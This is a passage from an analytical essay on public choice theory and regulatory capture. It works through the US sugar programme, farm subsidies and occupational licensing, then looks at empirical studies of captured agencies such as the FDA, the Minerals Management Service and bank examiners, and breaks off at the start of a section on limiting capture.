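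Congress soon began to undo the bargain behind the 1986 tax reform. It raised the top income tax rate to 31 per cent in 1990 and 39.6 per cent in 1993, and later added many new deductions and credits. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik compared the tax reform with airline deregulation and argued that a reform is more likely to last if it breaks up the institutions behind the old policy and gives people reasons to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation did both. It abolished the agency that had handed out routes, and airlines then rebuilt their networks around open competition. The 1986 Act left the tax-writing committees in place, so industries could ask them for new tax breaks the following year.

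### How often do broad interests win?

One clear case would refute the claim that organised groups always win. Trucking comes close, because the companies and drivers were still earning large rents when they lost. But their opponents were partly organised. The coalition for reform included businesses that shipped goods, and Becker's model allows for such customers to push back. Airline passengers were more scattered, and frequent business travellers may even have been made worse off by deregulation, but it is less certain that the airlines still had much to lose.

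These cases cannot show how often broad interests defeat organised ones, because scholars chose to study them for being surprising. Suppose that twenty industries have wasteful protection and three of them lose it. A book about those three will describe only defeats for organised groups, although seventeen of the twenty industries kept their protection. To estimate the rate, a researcher would need to list the protections that economists considered wasteful in, say, 1975, and count how many were still in force decades later.

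Derthick and Quirk were aware of the problem, and *The Politics of Deregulation* includes a chapter on the limits of reform, with sections on milk marketing, shipping and the Davis–Bacon Act, which sets minimum wages on federal construction projects. The favourable conditions of the late 1970s also did not last long. Noll observes in *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform* that the pace of reform dropped dramatically in the early 1980s, only a few years after reform began.

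## Sugar, farm subsidies and occupational licensing: where the theories fit

Public choice theory fits the evidence best on sugar, farm payments and occupational licensing. Congress set up the present system for keeping American sugar prices high in 1981, a year after it opened trucking to competition. Economists have criticised the sugar system for decades, much as they criticised the Civil Aeronautics Board, but Congress has kept renewing it and made it more generous in 2025.

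### How the sugar programme raises prices

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) lends money to companies that process sugar cane and sugar beet, and takes their sugar as security. If the market price falls too low, a processor can hand over the sugar and keep the money. Processors therefore have little reason to sell below the loan rate, a price per pound that Congress sets by law.

This guarantee could leave the government owning large stocks of sugar. In 2002 Congress told USDA to avoid that and to run the programme, as far as possible, at no cost to the government. In practice, USDA has to keep sugar scarce enough that its price stays above the loan rate. GAO's *Sugar Program* (2023) describes the limits on supply. Marketing allotments cap what American processors may sell for food. Import quotas let in a fixed amount of foreign raw sugar at a tariff of less than a cent a pound, and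 importers pay about 15 cents a pound on anything more. Mexico, the largest foreign supplier, has a separate agreement that sets minimum prices and maximum quantities.

In 2022, refined beet sugar cost 52.3 cents a pound wholesale in the United States, while the world price of refined sugar was 24.2 cents. The sugar programme accounts for only part of the gap, because importers would still have to pay for shipping, and American buyers would push up the world price if they could import freely.

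GAO estimates that producers gain between $1.4 billion and $2.7 billion a year. The country had about 14,000 sugar farms in 2022, so the average gain per farm was:

$1.4 billion ÷ 14,000 = $100,000

$2.7 billion ÷ 14,000 ≈ $190,000

Sugar users lose between $2.5 billion and $3.5 billion a year. Food companies may absorb some of this, so GAO puts the cost to consumers at between $1.0 billion and $3.4 billion. For each of about 333 million Americans, that is:

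$1.0 billion ÷ 333 million ≈ $3

$3.4 billion ÷ 333 million ≈ $10

A family of four therefore pays between $12 and $40 a year, usually without knowing it. The largest 1 per cent of sugar farms, about 140, have a quarter of the land. If their gains are proportional to their acreage, each receives between $2.5 million and $4.8 million a year.

The industry can also organise through its processors. Only 13 received marketing allotments in 2022, and at least 11 of them were farmers' co-operatives or belonged to families or companies that also grew sugar. Olson's problem of collecting money from thousands of farms is much easier to solve when their crops all pass through 13 companies.

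GAO's figures are rough because they come from studies published in 2000, 2002 and 2020. Just Food quotes USDA's complaints that an earlier GAO estimate overstated growers' benefits and used a poorly documented model. But even if growers gained only half as much as GAO's figures suggest, the average farm would receive at least $50,000 from a programme that costs each consumer a few dollars.

Growers answer that foreign governments subsidise sugar and depress the world price. They have a point, because American production costs are slightly below the world average. But Brazil, which supplies 40 per cent of world exports, gives its growers almost no support, while American growers get 42 per cent of their revenue from government support. Foreign subsidies also make sugar cheaper for American buyers, and they do not explain why sugar has more trade protection than any other American product.

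### Why sugar's opponents lose

The US sugar programme has organised opponents. Food Business News' *GAO report cites deficiencies in US sugar policy* reports that the Sweetener Users Association, which represents food and drink manufacturers, welcomed GAO's findings, while the growers disputed them. One study that GAO reviewed estimated that the confectionery workforce was 31 per cent smaller than it would have been without the programme.

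These companies told GAO that they pass most of the extra cost of sugar on to customers, so they may fight the sugar program less hard than their spending on sugar suggests. Corn syrup makers also side with the growers, because they sell more when sugar is expensive. In 1993 GAO advised Congress to lower the loan rate gradually, but GAO noted in 2000 that Congress did not do so in its 1996 farm law.

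The sugar programme fits poorly with Becker's expectation that efficient transfers would win out over wasteful ones. If the programme's net cost to the economy is about $1 billion a year, as GAO estimates, Americans lose roughly $1.40 to $1.70 for every dollar that producers gain. Sending the growers cheques would waste less, but cheques averaging $100,000 or more would appear in the federal budget, where critics could attack them every year. The current programme hides the cost in the price of foods such as biscuits.

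The 2025 budget law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, raised the loan rate for raw cane sugar by 22 per cent, from 19.75 to 24 cents a pound, and the rate for refined beet sugar by 29 per cent, from about 25.4 to 32.77 cents, according to The Fence Post's *Sugar industry wins higher support prices, but faces other problems*. USDA called these the first meaningful increases in 40 years. The law also extended the sugar programme through 2031.

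A higher floor costs consumers nothing while market prices stay well above it, as they had done since 2013. But prices were falling, and by late 2025 the margin for refined beet sugar had shrunk to 16 per cent. If prices fall further, USDA will have to restrict supply sooner than under the old rates.

The tariff limits the price growers can get, because once American prices are far enough above world prices, importers can pay the full tariff and still make a profit. *Sugar Tariff Debate Builds As Imports Pressure Growers* (St. James, 2026) reports that industry leaders were complaining about a rise in these high-tariff imports.

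### Who receives farm payments

Sugar growers get their support mainly from shoppers, but growers of corn, soybeans, wheat, cotton, rice and peanuts get much of theirs from taxpayers. Price Loss Coverage pays them when a crop's price falls below a reference price set by law. Agriculture Risk Coverage pays when revenue falls below a guaranteed level. Congress and USDA often add emergency aid.

Because these payments depend on acreage, large farms receive most of the money. Suppose a crop's price is 50 cents a bushel below its reference price, the yield is 150 bushels an acre, and the government pays on 85 per cent of a farm's registered acres:

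$0.50 × 150 × 0.85 ≈ $64 an acre

A farm with 100 acres gets about $6,400, and one with 2,000 acres gets about $128,000 before any cap. The Environmental Working Group, which campaigns against the present system, calculated that the top tenth of recipients got more than three-quarters of commodity payments between 1995 and 2021. The USDA economists Jonathan McFadden and Robert Hoppe found that in 2015 half of these payments went to farms whose operators had household incomes above $146,000, compared with a median of about $57,000 for all American households.

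Support has since grown. The Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act (H.R. 1)* explains that the 2025 bill would raise reference prices, revenue guarantees and the cap on payments to each recipient, and let some farmers register more land. Good (2026), in *Higher Federal Payments Won't Prevent Farm Income Decline*, reports USDA's December forecast that direct payments would reach $43.6 billion in 2026, up 51 per cent after inflation. That is nearly $130 for every American. Emergency and supplemental aid accounts for $27.1 billion of the total.

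Rook's *Government Payments Hit Record $55.4 Billion* (2026) gave a higher total in October, though even that would be below the 2020 peak after adjusting for inflation. The aid announced in 2026 included $8 billion to help with harvest costs, which USDA was promoting two weeks before the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *USDA Details $8 Billion Farm Aid as Trump's $5,000 Pledge Stays Conditional* (2026).

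### Why a small farm population gets so much

If politicians simply counted votes, farmers should have lost support as their numbers fell. Public choice theory predicts the opposite, because a smaller group costs everyone else less to support. If f is the share of the population that farms, then:

cost to each non-farmer = payment per farmer × f ÷ (1 − f)

When half the population farms, paying each farmer $10,000 costs each non-farmer $10,000. When 2 per cent farm, it costs each non-farmer $204.

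International history fits this prediction well. In *Markets and States in Tropical Africa* (1981), Robert Bates described how governments in mainly agricultural countries held down the prices farmers received, partly to give city dwellers cheap food. Kym Anderson and colleagues later found the same broad pattern across dozens of countries, with poor ones tending to tax farmers and rich ones to subsidise them. Part of the reason may be that rich governments can afford subsidies, while poor ones have little besides farming to tax.

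Another explanation is that each state has two US senators, so Wyoming has as many as California, which has more than sixty times as many people. This probably raises farm spending, but it cannot explain who gets the money. Wyoming's farmers mostly raise cattle, and neither of the two main crop programmes covers cattle.

Political deals may matter more. Since 1973, Congress has usually put farm support and food stamps, which help poor people buy groceries, into the same farm bill, which gives rural and urban members a reason to vote for each other's programmes. When House Republicans separated the two in 2013, the farm part passed by only 216 to 208.

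Recent events suggest that farm support can survive without this deal. The 2025 budget law raised farm support and cut food aid without any Democratic votes. In August 2026, a Senate committee rejected a new farm bill by one vote, with two Republicans absent. Koons (2026), in *Why the Farm Bill proposal failed in US Senate Ag committee*, explains that Democrats wanted a longer delay before states had to pay part of the cost of food stamps. Congress has not passed a full farm bill since 2018, yet payments have risen sharply. Farm support may be able to survive without the deal only while one party controls both Congress and the presidency.

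Many voters also like farmers and worry about the food supply. Public sympathy helps explain why farm support exists, but not why so much of it goes to large farms, since voters usually sympathise with small family farms in trouble. Sympathy and organised influence probably both matter, because voters accept the general idea of helping farmers, but farm groups have far more influence than voters over the subsidy formulas.

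### How occupations control entry

In the early 1950s, about 5 per cent of American workers needed a licence to do their jobs, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*. The share is now about one in five, or nearly 30 million people, as the Economic Innovation Group's *The Licensing Racket* (2025) reports. They include doctors and lawyers, but also barbers and, in some states, florists or auctioneers.

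Licensing usually starts when members of an occupation propose it to their state legislature. If the proposal passes, the state creates a board to decide who may enter the occupation and to discipline those who break its rules. Most of the board's members come from the occupation. They may sincerely want high standards, but each new requirement also keeps out competitors.

For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), the law professor Rebecca Allensworth attended these boards' meetings, mainly in Tennessee, and interviewed more than 180 people. She told Freakonomics Radio that the licence for alcohol and drug abuse counsellors was meant to be fairly easy to get, so that more people could find treatment. Counsellors then argued that their work was as important as that of other therapists, and the requirements rose over time. The job now takes more hours of supervised practice than becoming a physician.

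The same boards could be forgiving to people who already had licences. At the first meeting Allensworth attended, the medical board gave a doctor his licence back although he had traded drugs for sex with 11 patients. Much of the discussion was about how to make him use a chaperone without alerting his patients. After federal agents arrested about 30 Tennessee professionals for dealing opioids, she saw the boards go meeting after meeting without suspending them.

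The theory explains both the strict entry rules and the leniency towards dangerous members, since a board that protects people already in the occupation will do both. Excessive caution about public safety could explain only the strict entry rules.

However, Allensworth resists the word "corruption". The board members in the doctor's case had no personal connection to him. Most were physicians who saw someone rather like themselves and believed in second chances. Her study supports the prediction that boards favour their own occupation, but suggests that shared experience can produce this result without a plan to enrich members. It covers mostly one state and does not compare these boards with boards run by outsiders, so it cannot show how much a board's membership affects its decisions.

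### What licensing does to wages, jobs and customers

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, measured the effects of licensing by comparing the same occupations across states. For example, electricians need a state licence in Arizona but not in New Mexico. Kleiner and Soltas allowed for general differences between states and between occupations, and assumed that the remaining variation in licensing was essentially arbitrary. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises wages by 15 per cent, cuts employment by 29 per cent and destroys about 12 per cent of the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation.

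Workers bear about 70 per cent of this loss. The higher wage covers only about 60 per cent of what the required training costs them, including their time. Suppose a worker's pay rises from $40,000 to $46,000 a year. If the extra $6,000 covers 60 per cent of the training cost, that cost is equivalent to $10,000 a year, and a new entrant is $4,000 a year worse off.

Licensing laws often exempt people already doing the job from the new requirements. These workers get the extra $6,000 without the training, so they have good reason to lobby for a law that harms later entrants. Gordon Tullock called a similar problem the "transitional gains trap" in 1975. The first generation takes most of the profit, but later members have already paid to get in and would lose if the state repealed the rule, so they will defend it even if it never made them better off.

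Customers lose less, because they value a service more when it is licensed. If licensing raises the price by $10, they are willing to pay about $8 more, so they are about $2 worse off.

### The consumer-protection defence

Patients often cannot tell a good doctor from a bad one, even after treatment. If trained workers can't prove their skill, customers won't pay extra for it, and fewer people will train. A compulsory licence can fix this and also protect third parties, such as people walking past a building site.

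Some good evidence supports the defence. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that requiring midwives to have licences in the early twentieth-century United States reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 per cent. Kleiner and Soltas find that licensing does more for customers in occupations that more states license. Every state licenses some occupations, such as medicine, so Kleiner and Soltas have no unlicensed states to compare and instead extrapolate from this trend. They estimate that licensing in these occupations makes customers willing to pay 50 per cent more, enough for the benefits to exceed the costs.

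Elsewhere the evidence is weaker. In a 2000 study of air force recruits' teeth, Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found that stricter dental licensing raised prices without improving dental health. The Archbridge Institute's review of Allensworth's *The Licensing Racket* describes research on licensing and quality as mixed at best, partly because quality is hard to measure. Allensworth accepts that licensing makes sense for dangerous jobs that require professional judgement, according to Publishers Weekly's review of the book.

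The theory therefore explains licensing less fully than it explains sugar. The public may need surgeons to be licensed and still be worse off because surgeons run the licensing board. The case for licensing hair braiders at all is much weaker.

### Protections that narrow interests lost

Until 2004, the federal government supported the price of tobacco and limited how much American farmers could sell. The right to sell a certain amount, called a quota, was valuable, and many owners rented theirs to working farmers. Congress ended the system that year, which looks like a defeat for a classic narrow interest.

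By then, however, foreign competition and falling demand had forced large cuts in the quotas, and many growers wanted to stop paying rent for quota. Congress also gave owners $7 for each pound of quota and active growers $3 to accept the change. Cigarette manufacturers and importers had to fund the settlement, which came to about $10 billion over ten years. This fits Peltzman's account of deregulation better than trucking did, because the gains from regulation had shrunk. The compensation also offered a way out of Tullock's trap, which shows how reform can happen without the public defeating an organised group.

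The North Carolina dental board suffered a clearer defeat. Six of its eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When non-dentists began offering cheaper teeth whitening, dentists complained, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and drove the non-dentists out of the business.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, challenged the board. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the dentists, six to three. It held that a board controlled by active members of the occupation it regulates is not immune from competition law unless the state actively supervises it. States could keep such boards and comply by having officials review their decisions. Still, the dentists lost to a federal agency and a court whose members did not need dentists' votes.

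State legislatures have also made it easier for licensed workers to move between states. Arizona passed a broad law in 2019 to recognise licences from other states, and more than twenty states have since adopted similar laws. These laws open local markets to some competition, against the wishes of many professional groups. But they mostly help people who already have a licence, and do not reduce the training required of new entrants.

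### When narrow interests hold on

The people who pay for the surviving protections cannot easily see the cost. A shopper cannot find the cost of the sugar programme on a receipt, and a patient doesn't know what a dentist would charge if more people could enter the profession. Airline passengers, by contrast, could compare regulated fares with cheaper ones on flights within California. Farm payments are more visible because they appear in the budget, but few taxpayers know their own share.

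The cost to each person is also usually too small to fight over. Those with more at stake often have little reason or ability to resist. Food manufacturers can pass much of the price of sugar on to customers, and people kept out of an occupation by licensing take other jobs and never form a lobby. The truckers faced stronger opposition, both from businesses that shipped goods and from regulators who had begun to open the market themselves.

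Age also helps a rule survive, and the general status-quo bias in Congress is only part of the reason. Over time, people pay for a rule's benefits when they buy farmland or train for a licence. Ending the rule would then take away something they bought in good faith, so reform looks unfair as well as costly.

This list comes from cases whose outcomes are already known, so it needs testing on others, such as taxi licensing. For decades, many American cities limited the number of taxis, and passengers paid a little more for each ride without organising against the limits. Then Uber arrived with billions of dollars from investors and many customers it could ask to contact their representatives. The price of a New York taxi licence fell from more than $1 million in 2014 to less than $200,000 within about five years. The rules were old and the cost per ride was small, but the licence holders now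 had a well-funded opponent.

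## Regulatory agencies: how capture is diagnosed and how often it is found

Practising dentists ran the North Carolina dental board, so their influence over it was easy to explain. Most agencies employ officials who do not work in the industry they regulate, so anyone who says the industry controls those officials has to show how. Scholars have often alleged such control, but they disagree about what would prove it.

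The suspicion that regulators come to serve the industries they regulate is much older than Stigler's 1971 article. Novak (2014), in *A Revisionist History of Regulatory Capture*, notes that earlier American reformers knew private interests could corrupt public institutions, and that they meant regulation to restrain undue corporate influence. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that the commission would gradually adopt the railways' view and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people."

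Writers have often quoted Olney's letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected.

### What a diagnosis has to show

Critics mainly object that scholars infer capture from outcomes that favour industry. Stigler had recommended this method, writing that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects." The economist Roger Noll warned that every regulation makes somebody better off, so scholars who look for winners will always find some.

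Carpenter and Moss give an example from textile mills. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He presumed the cost of complying now protected them from new competitors. He may be right, but the limits could also have lasted because the public supported them, or because American institutions make any policy hard to change.

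An agency that serves only the public can also produce the pattern that scholars take for capture. Carpenter published a mathematical model of this in 2004, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose the first drug for a disease would help 10,000 patients a month, while a fifth drug would help only the 500 who do not respond to the other four. If an agency has time to speed up one review by a month, it helps 20 times as many patients by choosing the first drug. The first drug's maker then gets quick approval and a long period with few competitors, as it would if it had captured the agency.

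The definition of capture as an industry's repeated steering of regulation away from the public interest comes from Carpenter and Moss. It covers both statutes and the way agencies apply them. A researcher who diagnoses capture should therefore do three things:

1. State what the public interest requires, clearly enough that somebody else could show the statement to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards what the industry wanted.
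3. Show that the industry intended the change and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

If an agency tightened the import limit, for example, a researcher would need a record of the change, an estimate of what it cost households, and evidence, such as letters or minutes, that the producers had pressed for it and the agency had responded to their pressure.

The hardest part is agreeing on what the public interest requires. In an essay for ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, Carpenter suggests using the aims of Congress's statutes. This gives researchers something definite to compare with an agency's behaviour, but it assumes that the statutes served the public. By this standard, officials who keep sugar scarce would not count as captured, because they are doing what Congress told them to do.

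Posner (2014), in *The Concept of Regulatory Capture*, uses the term more narrowly. He counts an agency as captured only if firms have fought it and won, which excludes cases where Congress designed a law to protect an industry. On this view, if Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board to shield the airlines from competition, the board was doing its job. Carpenter and Moss think the board comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their three conditions for capture, although even there they find the proof of the industry's role incomplete.

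Posner also doubts that the word "capture" is still useful. Wallach explains in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* that the early theorists were writing about commissions that limited competition, whereas most disputes about bodies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concern how strict the rules should be.

### Weak, strong, corrosive and cultural capture

Capture also varies in how much harm it does. Suppose a safety rule prevents $10 billion of harm a year and costs $4 billion, for a net gain of $6 billion. If industry pressure weakens enforcement so that the rule prevents only $7 billion of harm at the same cost, the public still gains $3 billion, so the capture is weak. If the rule prevents only $3 billion of harm, the public loses $1 billion, so the capture is strong.

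Carpenter and Moss draw this distinction because critics often call for abolition as soon as they diagnose an agency as captured. In the weak case, abolishing the rule would cost the public $3 billion a year. The terms refer to the amount of harm rather than the industry's degree of control, so an agency that acted entirely for the industry would still count as weakly captured if the public gained something from its work.

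Stigler was mainly concerned with industries that obtain regulation to keep out competitors. In corrosive capture, firms instead get an agency to weaken its rules or stop enforcing them. Carpenter and Moss think much of the recent alarm about capture concerns this kind. Deregulation is a poor remedy for it, because the industry already wanted less regulation.

American banking offers a possible example. In 1992 Barbara Smiley sued Citibank for charging credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the case, the federal agency that supervises national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under this rule, only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, applied to the fees. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency and ruled for the bank. In 2003 the same agency proposed two rules to exempt national banks from more state laws. It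 received over 2,700 letters, and most of those that were not form letters opposed the rules, but the agency kept the main provisions.

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, strongly criticises the agencies that deregulated finance before 2007 but accepts that their behaviour is hard to classify as capture under the book's definition. The agencies' defenders could plausibly argue at the time that one national set of rules would make credit cheaper, and a bad outcome does not prove that a decision was unreasonable when officials made it.

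Kwak's explanation is cultural capture, in which regulators may favour an industry because they identify with the people in it, defer to their status or know them socially, without expecting any personal gain. This is plausible but hard to test. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and that the relevant data, such as whose children go to school together, are hard to find. Wallach also warns that a critic of the banks can dismiss any official who agrees with the banks as a victim of cultural capture, without answering the official's arguments.

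### Radio in 1927

In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission decided not to open more frequencies to broadcasting. The economist Thomas Hazlett treated this as a clear case of capture, in which existing stations kept the airwaves scarce to exclude competitors. The stations that stayed on the air benefited from scarcity, so the outcome fits his account.

Moss and Decker (2014), in *Capturing History*, reexamined the historical record and found that Hazlett had relied heavily on one magazine, *Radio Broadcast*, and that many other groups had opposed expansion. Engineers worried about interference, manufacturers feared that existing radio sets would become obsolete, and amateurs did not want to lose frequencies to commercial stations. The broadcasters disagreed among themselves, and some were the strongest supporters of expansion. The industry therefore fails the third condition, because it had no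 common intention to limit the airwaves. Some stations may still have lobbied for scarcity out of self-interest, but respectable groups also opposed expansion.

### Mine safety

American mine regulators often become stricter after an accident kills many miners, and critics say they then return to serving the mine owners. Gordon and Hafer (2014), in *Conditional Forbearance as an Alternative to Capture*, propose instead that inspectors respond to the elected politicians above them. Inspectors are easier on the industry when a Republican president wants them to be, and tougher under Democrats or after a disaster shocks the public. If mine owners simply controlled the agency, a new president should make little difference.

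Under this explanation, part of the question becomes whether mine owners have influenced the president, since a theory of captured inspectors cannot explain why inspections change after an election. Mine owners can give money to candidates, and a president who then relaxes inspections has done what they wanted. But voters also chose that president, often knowing that the party was friendly to business.

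It is also unclear how strict inspectors should be. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, measured accidents and productivity at mines in the same state as a disaster. In the second year afterwards, accident rates were 18 to 80 per cent lower and productivity was 11 per cent lower. The lost output was worth about 2.5 times as much as the improvement in safety. That calculation depends on the value economists put on a miner's life, and miners bear the danger while owners receive much of the profit. Still, it shows why researchers cannot assume that the stricter policy was the one in the public interest.

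### Offshore drilling before the 2010 spill

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and began a spill of about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the revenue. In 2008 investigators had reported that nine of 19 accused MMS employees took gifts from the industry and that two had sexual relationships with industry contacts.

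Those employees collected revenue and did not regulate drilling. The suspicion of capture was still reasonable, because a 2010 investigation found that inspectors in Louisiana had also accepted gifts, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating a job with it.

In *Captured by Disaster?*, Carrigan (2014) argues that the emphasis on production at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) came from Congress and the public. In a later chapter, *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counts the congressional hearings at which staff of the MMS or its successors testified. Many of these hearings covered more than one topic.

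| Period | All hearings | Regulation | Environment | Leasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1995 | 77 | 22 | 41 | 25 |
| 1996–2009 | 41 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| 2010 | 14 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 2012 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The only hearing on regulation between 1996 and 2009 was mostly about drilling on land. Every relevant law that Congress passed from 1995 to 2009 mainly encouraged exploration or raised revenue. One, passed in 2006, directed the MMS to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year. Nearly 70 per cent of that area had been closed to drilling.

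Public opinion had moved in the same direction. In 1990 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth, but by early 2010 growth led by 15 percentage points. The spill changed opinions only briefly, and in March 2011 growth led by 18 points.

Carrigan's evidence gives good reason to think that the MMS was following its political overseers and so was not captured in Posner's sense. His evidence that the public accepted lax safety rules is weaker. Gallup asked about growth and the environment in general, and people had little reason to worry about blowouts, since offshore spills over the previous 35 years had released only about 121,000 barrels in total. The oil industry also supported the push for more drilling, so some of its influence may have reached the agency through Congress.

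### Drug approval

Carpenter's own chapter in the book is about the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). As Wallach describes it, Carpenter finds that the agency does not fit the old view of regulators protecting established firms from competition, but he finds the charge of corrosive capture more plausible. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that fund much of the FDA's reviewing, and in return the agency has worked to deadlines. Carpenter thinks this dependence encourages hurried reviews and has helped the industry shape how people talk about drug regulation.

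In a 2008 article, Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although the FDA disputed some of the data. Rushed reviews would harm patients whatever the cause. Patients' groups wanted faster decisions as well as the companies, so to show capture, a researcher would also need evidence that the companies sought less careful reviews.

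A newer study follows the process inside a regulator in unusual detail. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By one estimate, the drug may have caused heart attacks in 88,000 to 140,000 Americans, 30 to 40 per cent of them fatal. British newspapers and politicians quickly blamed a captured regulator, and the press investigated an adviser with close links to Merck.

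Heims and Moxon (2024), in *Mechanisms of Regulatory Capture*, broke this accusation into steps and looked for evidence of each in the British regulator's decisions. To show capture through the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it regulates, they required evidence that an official stood to gain personally, argued the company's case and changed the decision. They also tested whether the company had overwhelmed the regulator with information, and whether a shared outlook had led officials to ignore critics.

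They found some signs of all three, but none amounted to a strong degree of capture. Industry influence alone could not explain why the regulator approved Vioxx and was slow to restrict it, though it may have been one of several causes.

### Who changes the rules

Before American agencies adopt a rule, they usually publish a draft and invite comments. In 2006 Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied nearly 1,700 comments on about 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether each comment asked for more regulation or less, and whether the final rule moved in that direction. Businesses submitted more than half of the comments, and the final rules tended to move the way businesses wanted. Other commenters had no detectable influence. The effect of business comments grew as their share of the total rose.

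In a 2011 study of some 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, Wendy Wagner and colleagues found a similar imbalance. Industry sent about four-fifths of the comments, and public interest groups did not comment on around half of the rules. More recently, Carpenter, Susan Webb Yackee and other researchers examined about 260,000 comments on the financial rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment and more successful at changing the rules, partly because their comments were more sophisticated.

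These results support the prediction that organised groups have an advantage over broad ones in agencies as well as legislatures. They are weaker evidence of capture, because a business may win by pointing out a real mistake in the draft. Wallach makes this objection to Susan Webb Yackee's chapter on transport rules from 2002 to 2005 in the Carpenter and Moss book. Yackee infers capture when an industry participates heavily and keeps getting its way, without saying what the public interest required. However, even if every business comment was accurate, an agency that hears mostly from one side will learn about that side's problems and miss other people's.

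### Tough and lenient bank examiners

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, uses a much cleaner comparison. Many American banks with state charters alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule, usually every 12 or 18 months. Both rate the same bank on the same scale, so differences between banks cannot explain why one examiner is consistently more generous.

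Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners then reversed some of these downgrades by raising ratings more often. In states where the gap between federal and state examiners was wider, more banks failed and banks were less likely to repay government aid, which suggests that the state examiners' leniency was harmful.

But Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that state examiners were favouring future employers. State examiners seem to have been more lenient mainly because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. An examiner may hesitate to downgrade a bank that lends to much of the town. The study therefore gives good evidence of harmful leniency, but not of capture as Carpenter and Moss define it.

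Political spending may buy leniency in other industries. In 2005 Gordon and Hafer studied 63 privately run American nuclear power plants. Plants whose owners spent more on politics complied less well with the rules, yet regulators monitored them less. Gordon and Hafer argue that companies use this spending to warn officials that they are willing to fight their decisions. This evidence comes closer to showing action by the industry, but it relies on a correlation and on their model of what the spending meant.

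### Regulators with an eye on their next job

Zingales (2014) argues in *Preventing Economists' Capture* that capture is pervasive because ordinary incentives push even honest regulators towards it. Regulators depend on firms for information, and the firms follow their work more closely than the public does. Many of the regulators' best career prospects are also in the industry they regulate, since their skills are less useful elsewhere.

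However, career prospects might lead an official to go easy on a possible employer as a favour, or to be especially tough in order to show off skills that an employer would pay for. Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both ideas in 2015 using the careers of 336 lawyers who had worked on 284 accounting cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The evidence mostly fitted the second idea, as lawyers enforced the law more aggressively when they had a private career ahead of them. Lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of doing favours.

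In a 2018 working paper, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found the opposite among American patent examiners. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. The extra patents seemed lower in quality, since later inventors cited them less.

One plausible reason for the difference is how visible the work is. A lawyer who wins a fraud case impresses every firm that follows it, while a lenient patent decision is one of thousands and may be noticed only by the applicant. But lawyers who are tough to advance their careers do not always serve the public, because they may choose cases that are easy to win over more important ones.

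More recent research shows that officials do think about their next jobs. Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao studied a rule that restricts what senior American officials can do after leaving government if their salary is above a certain threshold. They found an unusual number of officials paid just below it, which suggests that some gave up pay to avoid the restrictions. This is good evidence of a motive, but these officials may still decide cases fairly.

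### What a demanding test can miss

Carpenter and Moss admit that researchers using their standard may miss real capture, because firms seldom leave a record of their intentions. They accept this because they think false accusations are more common. Heims and Moxon would drop the requirement of intent, since regulators who share an industry's outlook can harm the public without any company planning it.

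Suppose, for illustration, that an industry has captured 30 of 100 agencies. A loose test that counts any agency whose decisions benefit the industry might identify all 30, but also 35 of the other 70, so more than half of its findings of capture would be wrong. A strict test that requires proof of intent might correctly identify six agencies and wrongly identify one. Its findings would be much more reliable, but 24 of the 93 agencies it didn't identify would still be captured, so a failure to prove capture is weak evidence that an agency is free of it.

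Researchers also need to apply the same test to every case. Wallach complains that the book is stricter with old claims of capture than with new ones. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's chapter treats the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco in the 1990s as a victory over industry influence. Wallach replies that people had other reasons to doubt the plan, such as the risk of a complete ban and a black market. And in the 2000s Philip Morris lobbied for FDA regulation, which could have protected it from new competitors.

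Nobody knows how often capture occurs. Carpenter and Moss suspect that weak capture is fairly common, and the agencies in their book do not seem to be under complete industry control. But scholars chose these agencies because of accusations, scandals or disasters, so researchers cannot estimate a rate from these cases. A better estimate would need a random sample of agency decisions, much like the sample of 98 lobbying issues that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. The sample should include routine decisions such as patent grants and bank ratings, which few outsiders watch and where researchers have found some of the clearest evidence of leniency.

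## What has been shown to limit capture

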